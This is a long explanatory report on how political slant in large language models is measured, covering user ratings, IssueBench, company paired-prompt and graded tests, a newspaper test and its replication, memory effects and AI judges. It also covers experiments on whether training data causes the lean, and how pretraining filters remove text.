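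The quiz is still somewhat informative, since both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under all ten wordings. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) still uses it, partly because other quizzes have put models on the same side, but limits its conclusions to positions on the quiz. However, agreement among quizzes is weak evidence about how a model writes a speech. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing the uses people worry about, with many wordings, and limiting claims to the setting tested.

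### Ratings by Democrats and Republicans

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then asked Americans to compare pairs of anonymised answers and rate their slant (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 assessments, about 18 each.

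On 18 of the 30 questions, users saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven, so Republican suspicion alone doesn't explain the result. Users rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted, about four times as much as Google's, and those of Elon Musk's xAI as the second furthest left. The ratings for Google and DeepSeek did not differ significantly from neutral.

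When asked about the death penalty, one of Alibaba's models recommended abolishing it because this "promotes fairness". It did not mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime, and users saw the answer as left-leaning. When researchers instructed models to be neutral, users found the answers less biased and of higher quality. The Polarization Research Lab reports that the drop in perceived slant was largest among Republicans.

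Perceived slant is a poor measure when the facts are settled, because many people can still see a correct answer as partisan. Hall accepts this. Harrison reports that surveys of this size are also too expensive to repeat regularly. A developer who releases a new model every few months needs a cheaper test, at least between surveys.

### IssueBench

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built a much larger test, *IssueBench*, starting from 1.77 million opening messages in real chatbot conversations. They used GPT-4 to find the political messages and extracted 212 issues. Four graduate students turned requests for writing help into 3,916 templates by replacing the subject with a blank and keeping everything else, including spelling mistakes and details such as "a very bad and chaotic rap". Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative version, so the full set contains 3,916 × 212 × 3 =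 2,490,576 prompts.

The researchers used 1,000 templates in their experiments and collected five responses to each prompt from each of eight models, which gave 5,000 texts per model on every neutrally worded issue. Llama 3.1-70B then sorted the texts into five stances, from entirely favourable to entirely unfavourable, with a separate class for refusals.

GPT-4o-mini took the same stance in at least half of its texts on 180 of the 212 issues. On 111 of those 180, the stance was for or against rather than neutral. Taking a side is sometimes desirable, since 25 of the issues concern crime or hateful ideologies, and very few people want a balanced essay on a subject like domestic violence. The model was usually neutral on the ethics of abortion, but it consistently wrote in favour of gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, issues that divide American voters.

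Users could usually override the default lean by asking. When asked, GPT-4o-mini wrote favourably about 167 issues and unfavourably about 197. However, the more favourable its default texts on an issue were, the less often it wrote a wholly unfavourable text on request (a correlation of −0.65), so a default lean can affect even users who explicitly ask for the other side.

To compare the models with the parties, Röttger and colleagues matched 20 issues to votes on iSideWith, a website where people record their positions. They scored models and voters in the same way:

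position = share in favour − share against

On same-sex marriage, the models scored between 0.91 and 0.95, compared with 0.96 for Democrats and −0.24 for Republicans. Across the 20 issues, the models were on average about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans, and they were closer to Republicans on at most three issues. On ten issues the models were more extreme than either party, so describing them as Democratic understates how one-sided some of their writing was. On the death penalty, for example, Democrats were almost evenly split (−0.04), while the models opposed it (around −0.5).

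The iSideWith voters are volunteers, the 20 issues may not represent American politics as a whole, and the eight models date from 2024. The models behaved almost identically, except for the Chinese model Qwen on Chinese politics, so the cause of the lean was probably not specific to one company.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test of whether a model treats opposing political sides equally. The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with the prompts in each pair written from opposite sides. They cover nine types of task, including persuasive essays, funny stories and evaluations of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on whether the tested model helped both sides equally well, whether each answer acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused.

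Here is an invented pair, taken from prompt to score:

- Prompt A: "Write a persuasive essay arguing that Democrats have the better health care policy."
- Prompt B: "Write a persuasive essay arguing that Republicans have the better health care policy."

Suppose the model answers prompt A with six paragraphs of studies and figures, and prompt B with three paragraphs of generalities and a closing warning that many experts disagree. The refusal rate is 0 out of 2, and the rate of acknowledging opposing views is 1 out of 2. To score even-handedness, the judge reads both answers together and estimates the probability that they match in depth, engagement and evidence. If the estimate is 0.15 and the pass mark is 0.5, the pair fails. If seven of the nine pairs on health care pass, the score for that topic is 7 ÷ 9, or 78 percent. The model's overall score is the share of all 1,350 pairs that pass.

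That score leaves out which side received the better essay. Ten failures out of 100 pairs give 90 percent whether all ten favoured Democrats or five favoured each party. A tester can recover the direction from the same judgments:

direction = (pairs favouring the left − pairs favouring the right) ÷ all pairs

This gives 0.10 in the first case and 0 in the second.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, followed by Grok 4 (96), Claude Opus 4.1 (95), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94), GPT-5 (89) and Llama 4 Maverick (66). With 1,350 pairs, sampling error is about one percentage point, so the order of the top four means little. The comparison with GPT-5 is also uneven, because Anthropic ran Claude with a system prompt that asks for political balance and ran GPT-5 without a system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that such prompts can noticeably change the result. Gemini, which also had no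 system prompt, still scored highest.

For newer models, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95 percent for Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6. These scores are so close to the maximum that the test can barely measure further improvement, though it could still detect a decline.

### OpenAI's graded answers

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions. The test covers 100 topics, each with five versions of a question, ranging from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative question begins "Our country is being invaded".

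A version of GPT-5 grades each answer for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes
- amplifying the slant of the question
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing without a good reason

The grader combines these into a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. OpenAI gives worst-case scores of 0.138 for its older model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and reports that the GPT-5 models score about 30 percent lower. Even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero, so the scores are more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether one is neutral. Bias was slight on neutral questions and moderate on charged ones, and charged liberal questions had the strongest effect.

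OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses, or fewer than 100,000 per billion, show signs of political bias. The total includes recipes, computer code and everything else people ask for, and OpenAI does not say what share is political. If 1 percent of responses were political, up to 1 percent of those could show bias. If only 0.1 percent were political, up to 10 percent of those could.

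OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), which it updated in October before the midterms, contains no new scores and refers readers to the 2025 evaluation.

### The Washington Post's test

On June 24, 2026, the Washington Post published Kevin Schaul's test of six chatbots, whose results appeared to contradict the companies' claims. The Post recorded whether each answer to a political question gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 percent of its answers. Grok and Gab's Arya, which their makers position as conservative, leaned left more often than not.

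Wulfsohn (2026), in *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds*, reported for Fox News that ChatGPT showed left-leaning bias "80% of the time". The figure applies only to the Post's questions and its instructions to write no more than 30 words at the level of a 14- or 15-year-old.

A replication published on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, removed these conditions one after another. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained only left-leaning arguments.

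| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0 | 43.3 |
| No word limit | 62.0 | 16.7 |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0 | 9.3 |
| No system prompt or fringe questions | 15.8 | 0 |

With the Post's instructions, the replication got 38.0 percent for Claude and came close to the Post's result for GPT-5.5. The "fringe" questions included whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. Most Republicans would also say no, so that answer is poor evidence of a left lean. The replication kept only questions on which at least 30 percent of each party's supporters chose the answer assigned to their side.

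The percentages are consistent with 30 questions with five answers each, of which 19 questions remained after filtering. If so, 36 of GPT-5.5's 51 left-only answers without a system prompt came from the 11 excluded questions. Thirty questions is also a small sample. If the Post's questions were a random sample of political questions, which they probably were not, the 95 percent confidence interval around its 80 percent figure would run from about 63 to 90 percent.

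The replication does not show that GPT-5.5 is unbiased. On the 19 remaining questions, AI judges also recorded whether an answer favoured one side after mentioning both. They found at least some preference for the left in 72.6 percent of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5 percent of Claude's. The same GPT-5.5 answers look one-sided 15.8 percent of the time when the scoring rule counts only missing arguments, and 72.6 percent when it also counts arguments that the answer mentions but gives less weight.

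A 30-word answer is not completely unrealistic either, since people read brief AI summaries above search results. The Post's finding may be a fair warning about very short answers, but it is much weaker evidence about a typical conversation with ChatGPT.

### Why the scores disagree

The companies' low figures and the Post's high ones can all be accurate because they measure different things. Anthropic's paired test measures whether a model serves both sides equally when each asks for help. A model could write two equally good essays on request and still favour the left whenever a user asks an open question, in which case it would get full marks on Anthropic's test and a poor score on the Post's.

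OpenAI scores the severity of bias, so an answer that leans slightly left adds only a little to the average. The Post only classified each answer as one-sided or not, and a model has little room to present a second side in 30 words. OpenAI's estimate for real traffic also divides by a far larger number of answers. OpenAI reported on GPT-5 and older models, while the Post tested GPT-5.5.

The table sets three of the tests side by side.

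| Company | Users' ratings, 2025 | Anthropic's paired prompts, 2025 | The Post's questions, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Close to neutral | 97% even-handed | Both sides in 93% |
| xAI | Second most left-leaning | 96% even-handed | Left more often than not |
| OpenAI | Most left-leaning | 89% even-handed | Left only in 80% |
| DeepSeek | Close to neutral | Not tested | Among the two most left-leaning |

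Google does well on all three tests, and OpenAI does worse than Google on each. That consistency is better evidence than any single score. xAI's position depends heavily on the method. DeepSeek's position changed between tests, either because the methods differed or because the company had released new models. A claim that "Grok is neutral" or "DeepSeek leans left" needs to include the name of the test.

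### Memory and web search

All of these tests use questions without a personal history, but chatbots can draw on a user's earlier conversations. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Center for Information Technology Policy, 2026) describes how Princeton researchers examined the effect just before the 2026 midterms. They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent election questions through each participant's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off.

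ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary even when nothing has changed. Repeating the questions let the researchers compare the difference between a personalised and an ordinary answer with the difference between two ordinary answers. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to 3 (favours the Republican side) without knowing whether memory was on.

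Memory increased the difference in slant by 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party. When asked for voting advice, ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in 2 of 576 answers. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone.

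These effects are small, and the Center describes its analysis as preliminary. An ordinary audit could easily miss them. If memory moves Democrats' answers left and Republicans' answers right by the same amount, the average over all users does not change. To detect the shift, an auditor has to compare each person's answers with and without memory, and record the person's party separately.

Another gap is web search, which OpenAI left out of its 2025 evaluation because it involves separate systems for finding and selecting sources. Yet in Anthropic's tests with more than 600 prompts about the midterms, Opus 4.7 searched the web 92 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 95 percent of the time. Few users who ask these products about elections would therefore receive the kind of answer tested with search switched off.

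### AI judges of slant

IssueBench, both companies' tests and the Princeton audit use language models to grade answers, because there are too many for people to read. Checks on these graders are encouraging but do not rule out shared errors.

Röttger and colleagues compared Llama 3.1-70B's labels with human labels on 500 responses. The model scored 0.77 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and false labels, and 0.88 when they merged the "only" and "mostly" labels for each side. It almost never confused a favourable text with an unfavourable one. Llama 3.1-70B was also one of the eight models under test, as Llama 3-70B was in Xu and colleagues' study of court cases.

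Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, acting as judges, agreed on the even-handedness of 92 percent of pairs, compared with 85 percent agreement among human graders in a similar exercise. Agreement was high partly because the scores were high. The six models passed on an average of 89.5 percent of pairs, and two judges who passed that share at random would agree on 0.895² + 0.105², or about 81 percent. The real judges' agreement was about 11 percentage points above that.

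The two judges differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on whether a polite evasion counts as unequal treatment, and people could reasonably disagree about that.

Agreement between judges also can't reveal a bias they share. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) had models classify news articles by slant. Like the OLMo 2 auditors' classifier, the models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. They also recognised 19.2 percent of far-left content but only 2.0 percent of far-right content, so a judge with these faults could overlook answers that lean right. The main protection against this is having people from both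 parties rate the same answers as the AI judges.

### A protocol for testers

A tester could combine these methods as follows.

1. Collect requests from real use, including open questions, writing tasks and requests for advice. Leave out artificial conditions such as a 30-word limit unless the product imposes them. Use issues on which the parties' supporters really disagree, and test settled facts separately for accuracy.
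2. Write each request in about ten ways and run each version several times. Report how far the result moves between wordings as well as the average.
3. For every issue, include a neutral request and a matched pair from opposite sides. Record which side got the better answer, and compare refusals.
4. Have equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans rate a random sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them. Publish the two groups' ratings separately. In other countries, use supporters of the main parties there.
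5. Let AI judges from at least two developers grade the remaining answers. Check them against the human sample, especially on answers they call neutral, and reverse the order of each pair to see whether the verdict changes.
6. Run the whole set with web search off and again with it on. If the product has a memory, repeat part of the test in the accounts of consenting users from both parties, with memory on and off.

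## Finding out whether the data caused the lean

A researcher can test whether training text causes a political lean by training copies of one model on different text and asking every copy the same questions. The copies start from the same weights, and the researcher keeps the amount of text and the training settings the same. The effect of text A compared with text B is then

effect = score of the copy trained on A − score of the copy trained on B

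Comparing a further-trained copy of a model with the original is less reliable than comparing two copies trained on different posts, because any further training can change a model's answers. Suppose a model scores −1 on a scale where negative numbers mean left. A copy trained on left-wing forum posts scores −3, and a copy trained on gardening posts scores −2. The first copy moved two points left, but only one of those points can come from the politics of the posts, because the copy trained on gardening posts also moved one point left.

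Most of these experiments train a finished model on additional text, which takes far less computing than training a new one from scratch. But the new text then comes last in training and is concentrated, whereas in a real corpus the same posts might be a few percent of the text, mixed in with everything else. These experiments can therefore show that the text can shift a model's bias, but they give a poor estimate of how much a platform has shifted the bias of any real model.

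### Partisan news and Reddit posts

The best-known experiment is Feng, Park and colleagues' *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023). They assembled six text collections of similar size, one each for left, centre and right from news outlets and from Reddit. For Reddit's "centre" they used communities that are not about politics. They removed posts that a classifier flagged as hateful because they wanted to study the effect of ordinary partisan writing.

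They then continued the pretraining of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a model that fills in blanks instead of writing text, and gave each copy the Political Compass Test. RoBERTa filled in the blank in "I ... with this statement", and the researchers compared the total probability of words such as "agree" and "endorse" with that of words such as "disagree" and "refute". GPT-2 wrote short responses, and a second model judged whether each response agreed with the statement.

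The models generally moved toward the political leaning of the text. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03 on a scale from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative). Most other shifts were small. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news changed it by 0.64. News had more effect on the economic score, changing it by 0.90 points compared with 0.61 for Reddit. Feng and colleagues suggest that forum users argue more about social questions, while news coverage focuses more on the economy.

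In the Reddit average of 1.60, shifts in opposite directions probably cancel out. If the average ignored direction, a six-point move in one of the three copies would be enough to bring it to at least 2.

The researchers also split each collection at January 20, 2017, the day of Donald Trump's first inauguration. Most copies trained on the later text ended up farther from the centre. Training for longer or on more partisan text did not push RoBERTa to the extremes.

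The quiz's faults leave little confidence in the sizes of these shifts, but their direction is more trustworthy. When Röttger and colleagues reworded the question to GPT-3.5, its social score changed by 2.5 points, about four times the average effect of news in Feng and colleagues' experiment. But Feng and colleagues gave copies of the same model the same wording, so wording alone cannot explain why left and right text moved their scores in opposite directions.

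### Effects on hate speech and misinformation detection

Feng and colleagues next trained RoBERTa and four of its partisan copies on the same labelled examples to detect hate speech and misinformation. The first two columns of figures below give accuracy in percent, averaged over the two possible labels. The last two give scores for hate speech aimed at particular groups.

| Extra pretraining | Hate speech | Misinformation | Against Black people | Against white people |
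|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7 | 88.8 | not given | not given |
| Left news | 88.8 | 88.6 | 89.9 | 86.2 |
| Left Reddit | 88.8 | 87.8 | 89.8 | 85.1 |
| Right news | 88.5 | 86.5 | 88.8 | 86.4 |
| Right Reddit | 88.3 | 86.0 | 88.0 | 86.9 |

Overall accuracy at detecting hate speech barely changed, but the copies made errors about different groups. The left-leaning copies were better at recognising hatred of Black, Muslim and gay people, and the right-leaning copies were slightly better at recognising hatred of white people. One exception to this pattern was that the copy trained on right-leaning Reddit posts was the worst of the four at recognising hatred of men.

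When judging misinformation, the left-leaning and right-leaning copies were each stricter about the other side's outlets. The right-leaning copies were also less accurate overall, though accuracy was measured by agreement with the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

A developer who checked only the overall hate speech score would have missed the differences between groups. Feng and colleagues found that combining the partisan copies' predictions raised accuracy to 90.2 percent for hate speech and 90.9 percent for misinformation. The gain may not come from the mix of viewpoints, because combining several models often helps whatever their politics, and the researchers compared the combination only with single models.

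### Single communities

Wald and Pfahler (2023), in *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, looked at how models describe groups of people. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open model, on posts and replies from each of six sources: four Reddit collections, a Christian forum and a Muslim forum. Each copy wrote 13,300 short texts in response to prompts such as "What do you think about" followed by the name of a group. A program called VADER then scored each text from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive).

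The table gives two gaps in average sentiment, which can be calculated from the published scores.

| Training text | Christians minus Muslims | Rich minus poor |
|---|---|---|
| None added (GPT-Neo) | 0.130 | 0.420 |
| ChristianChat | 0.236 | 0.129 |
| Ummah (Muslim forum) | 0.031 | 0.115 |
| r/NoNewNormal (against Covid measures) | 0.137 | 0.174 |
| Covid posts from all of Reddit | 0.025 | 0.265 |
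| r/WallStreetBets | 0.007 | 0.175 |
| Cryptocurrency forums | 0.038 | 0.086 |

The Christian forum widened the first gap and the Muslim forum narrowed it, as one would expect if a model absorbs a community's attitudes. The original model was also much more negative about poor people than about rich people, and, more surprisingly, all six collections of social media text reduced this second gap. GPT-Neo's developers had tried to collect high-quality text from academic sources, but the model was still biased.

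Wald and Pfahler attribute the differences between the models to the datasets, because they kept everything else the same. But they trained only one model on each dataset, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. VADER also makes mistakes, such as giving a strongly positive score of 0.649 to a text that insulted women's intelligence. It may also count the word "poor" as negative wherever it appears, although that would affect all seven models.

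Neither experiment tested age, but *OpinionGPT* (Haller, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2023) included it. The researchers used subreddits where only members of a named group are supposed to answer questions, such as r/AskOldPeople and r/AskConservatives. They trained 11 versions of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on upvoted answers from 13 of these communities. The versions represent four parts of the world, liberals and conservatives, men and women, and three age groups. To keep the groups separate, the researchers dropped users who had commented in more than one related community, such as those for liberals and conservatives.

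The conservative version gave an answer against stricter gun laws, and the liberal version gave one in favor of a national gun registry. The results for age are less clear. A summary table lists the teenage and "old people" versions as opposed to stricter gun laws, but in the full answers printed with it, the teenage version's answer favors more thorough background checks and the "old people" version's answer begins with "Yes".

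OpinionGPT is more a demonstration than an experiment, because Haller and colleagues judged the versions mainly by reading their answers. They also included the subreddit's name in every prompt. Llama 2 may already have learned to imitate how people on r/AskConservatives talk, in which case the name could have produced some of the effect. The researchers warn that the versions represent only the members of each group who post on Reddit. The groups also overlap, and the women's version answered the gun question as an Australian.

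### Larger models and newer experiments

Waight and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment on the same 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. They continued pretraining copies of the model, each on one of three kinds of Chinese text: news scripted by the state, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random web pages. They then gave every copy the same standard post-training in English.

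All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable to the Chinese government, so comparing only with the original model would have been misleading. Scripted news had the strongest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted documents, the model gave a more favourable answer in Chinese than the original did almost 80 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no change. The copy trained on random pages answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy, while the copy trained on scripted news answered no and cited "people's democracy".

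The second group of articles covered the same events under the same media system, so neither the subject nor the language explains the extra effect of the scripts. The effect persisted after post-training. It also carried over to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems, as Waight and colleagues report on their project page. This is the strongest evidence here that political text in pretraining can change an assistant's answers, but it doesn't show how large any effect from Reddit or X is. Llama 2's original training data contained little Chinese, so there was less existing text to dilute the effect of the new documents than there would be for English forum posts.

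Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct recent experiment with social media text, though it did not measure political lean or attitudes to age. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, they continued the pretraining of four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on posts from X. One set contained short posts with more than 500 likes, reposts and replies, and the control set contained long posts with none. Both sets had about 1.2 million tokens, and every copy of the models then received the same instruction training. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on scales from 0 to 100.

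| | Original | Long, ignored posts | Short, popular posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on science questions, with step-by-step reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| Risk score for harmful requests | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |
| "Psychopathy" on a personality questionnaire | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |

About half of the rise in the psychopathy score also appeared in the control copy, so that half cannot be due to popular posts in particular. When the researchers sorted posts by quality instead, the score varied between 9.3 and 46.1 with no consistent relation to the share of junk, so it is probably unreliable. The fall in reasoning followed the amount of popular text much more closely.

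The result matters for developers who keep only upvoted posts, because choosing text by popularity can change a model in ways unrelated to politics. It is not evidence that posts from X make a model left-wing, right-wing or ageist.

### Why studies disagree about base models

If pretraining text causes the lean, base models should already have it. Studies disagree about whether they do. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) audited the OLMo corpora in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* and found that OLMo 3's base model took the same side as the finished assistant on policy issues. The base model's stances had a correlation of about 0.91 with those in the pretraining data, which rose only to about 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning. They conclude that this match forms during pretraining, though they describe the link as associative, not causal.

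Other studies find the lean mainly in assistants. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) reports that base models' answers showed no skew on average, and that a lean appeared after supervised fine-tuning. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) put 89 political statements to 11 models in 30 ways and also found that the tuned models were generally further left. Santurkar and colleagues likewise found that OpenAI's feedback-trained models matched liberal and well-educated people better than its base models did.

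Part of the disagreement comes from noise. Base models often ignore a question or reply incoherently, and random answers pull an average toward zero. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) warns that this could make neutral post-training look as if it had added bias. If a base model answers meaningfully a fraction q of the time and at random otherwise, then

measured lean = q × true lean

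If an assistant has a true lean of −0.4 and q = 0.3, a tester would measure −0.12. An assistant with the same lean that always answered properly would score −0.4 and look more than three times as biased.

A tester could estimate q with simple true-or-false questions in the same format. A model that answers 30 percent of them properly and guesses the rest would get 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5, or 65 percent, right. Dividing the measured lean by 0.3 would then recover −0.4, provided the model answers the same share of both kinds of question properly.

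The studies also measure different things. Ceron and colleagues used correlation, which doesn't change if noise shrinks all eight of a base model's stances by the same proportion. Faulborn and colleagues measured the size of the lean, and their score is zero for a model that agrees with both a statement and its opposite, as an easily led base model might. The first method can therefore find a lean in base models where the second finds hardly any.

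Averaging across issues can also hide partisan answers. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters. They found that models that seemed moderate overall often gave strongly partisan answers on particular topics, which cancelled out in the average. A base model with no average skew may also have strong leanings on individual topics.

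Random answers from the base model cannot explain every change in post-training. In Bladon and Bent's comparison, post-training moved Qwen from neutrality about China to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour, or choosing China about 95 percent of the time. If the base model had shared that preference but answered at random 70 percent of the time, it would still have favoured China in about 63 percent of answers (0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 50) rather than being neutral. Post-training must therefore have added most of the preference or brought out one that the base model hardly expressed.

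The most likely explanation for political lean is that models acquire a lean on many issues in pretraining, and post-training makes it stronger and more consistent. Ceron and colleagues' data fit this explanation. The OLMo 3 fine-tuning data contained proportionally less political text than the pretraining data, but the positions in it were significantly stronger on five of the eight issues. Ceron and colleagues could follow only one family of models through every stage, though, and other developers' post-training may work differently.

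### Other possible causes

Within post-training, the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning seem to matter more than the judgments used later in preference training. *Value Drifts* (2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through training and found that supervised fine-tuning generally set their values, while preference training on widely used datasets rarely changed them much. With specially constructed preference data, different training methods produced different values from the same data. A company's private preference data could therefore have more effect than the public datasets.

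The people who judge answers may introduce a lean without anyone intending it. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* points out that they may apply the norms of their own social circle or choose what they think their employer wants. Reward models can also lean. To separate these causes, a developer would start from one fine-tuned model and change only the raters or only the reward model. If a lean appears with one group of raters but not another, it comes from the raters' judgments.

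Training a model to be accurate could also make it lean. If the evidence supports one party's position on climate change, a model trained to be correct will side with that party on the issue. Ceron and colleagues leave the relation between political stances and factual accuracy to future work. Accuracy cannot explain the whole lean, because it should produce none on questions of value, and the models in IssueBench wrote mostly against the death penalty, which is only partly a question of fact.

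The lean may also come from text other than social media. Feng and colleagues showed that training on news can shift a model's political lean, and a typical corpus contains far more news and general web text than Reddit posts. The four pretraining corpora that Ceron and colleagues examined leaned the same way on every issue, with an average correlation of 0.96, although their developers collected and filtered them differently. OLMo 2's data leaned left even though it had no separate Reddit collection. None of these experiments isolates the effect of academic writing, so its contribution to the lean is unknown.

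### The missing experiment

The decisive test would be to pretrain models from scratch with and without a platform's text, keeping everything else equal. No published experiment has done this and then measured the models' political lean or attitudes to age. Waight and colleagues say that training many large models on different data mixtures would be prohibitively expensive.

Pretraining a small model takes little enough compute to repeat with different data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained one-billion-parameter models on clean web text with posts from the forum 4chan added, in proportions from 0 to 25 percent. They trained each version twice, and each run took under 12 hours on 16 graphics processors. They were studying toxicity and did not test for political lean.

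Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, came even closer to testing whether the data caused the lean. They pretrained models of up to one billion parameters on 25 versions of training data, including Dolma with and without its Reddit portion. They trained the largest models three times each and released all the models, but their benchmarks covered question answering and computer code, not political lean or attitudes to age.

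"Everything else equal" can mean two things. Li and colleagues kept the clean text constant, so adding forum posts made the corpus larger. Magnusson and colleagues fixed the total amount of training, so a model without Reddit reads more of everything else. If the replacement text leans the same way as Reddit, removing Reddit will seem to have no effect. A full experiment would therefore need at least four versions of the corpus:

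- the complete corpus
- the corpus without the platform's posts, with other text making up the total
- the corpus without an equal amount of randomly chosen text, made up in the same way
- the corpus with the posts, but without pages that the platform's links or votes helped to select

The third version shows how much removing text changes the answers, whatever the text says. The fourth tests the influence of Reddit's voters on pages that other people wrote, since deleting comments doesn't remove that influence. Each model should then receive the same post-training, so that it can answer questions properly, and be tested for political lean and age stereotypes.

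The effect may be hard to detect. An earlier version of Dolma contained 80 billion tokens of Reddit text, according to *OLMo* (2024), or about 3 percent of the total. At that share, a training run of 100 billion tokens would include 3 billion tokens of Reddit text. That is over 2,000 times as much as Xing and colleagues used, but it would be mixed with 97 billion other tokens.

Repeated runs of the same model also differ by chance. With three runs of each model, the difference between the averages must exceed about 2.3 times the standard deviation between runs to be statistically significant. Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 2 percentage points on most of their benchmarks. If a political test were equally noisy, a real effect of 4 points could fail to reach significance with three runs.

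A researcher could start by testing the existing models, which would require no new training. Because these are base models, the researcher should compare the probabilities they give to matched sentences rather than ask for opinions. The sentences could praise and criticize the same policy, or make the same comment about an old and a young worker. A large difference between the models trained with and without Reddit would be the first direct evidence that a platform's posts cause a lean. A small difference would not rule out Reddit's influence, because the web pages in both versions may still reflect its users' choices.

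## Blocklists and filters: whose text is removed

Developers rarely pretrain on raw web text. They first delete pages that seem abusive, pornographic or badly written, and each way of choosing those pages removes more text by or about some groups than others. The common filters don't target political lean or ageism, but a developer who wants to reduce either still needs to know what these filters remove, because they can introduce another skew.

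### How each filter decides

A word blocklist is the simplest filter. When Google's researchers built C4, they dropped every page that contained any word on a public list originally compiled to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. The list includes "sex", so the filter removes a leaflet on safe sex as well as a pornographic story.

Because one match is enough, long pages are at greater risk. If each 100-word passage of a harmless page has a chance p of containing a listed word, a page with n passages has this chance of removal:

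P(removed) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If every 100 words of a page have a 1 percent chance of containing a blocked word, a 300-word page has a 3 percent chance of removal and a 3,000-word page has a 26 percent chance. C4's word list also removed longer documents more often. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that the list cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of 8 percent, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion, a loss of 21 percent. The removed documents therefore averaged 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that remained.

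A web address blocklist removes everything on the sites it lists and nothing from other sites. This takes little computation because the program doesn't need to read the pages, but a large forum could be removed entirely because of one abusive section.

Developers who use a toxicity classifier delete text that scores above a threshold they choose. The classifier can partly account for context, but it learned from examples people labelled, so it can repeat their misjudgments. Different classifiers also flag different sentences. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that profanity-check, the classifier used for an older corpus called the Pile, flagged only 36 percent of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged.

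GPT-3's quality filter, which compared pages with a reference sample, was a logistic regression. It has this form:

P(high quality) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Each x records how often a word or phrase appears, and each w is a weight learned in training. Wording typical of the reference sample raises the score. Some developers delete every page that scores below a cutoff, while OpenAI gave higher-scoring pages a better chance of being kept. Other quality filters use fixed rules. The rules for DeepMind's Gopher model removed pages that were too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols, or that lacked common words such as "the" and "with".

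### What developers disclose

The survey of 55 technical reports by Stranisci and Hardmeier shows which developers used which method. The table gives examples.

| Method | Models |
|---|---|
| Trusted sources only, with no filter | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Fixed rules, including word blocklists | T5, Falcon, Gemma |
| Web address blocklist | Falcon |
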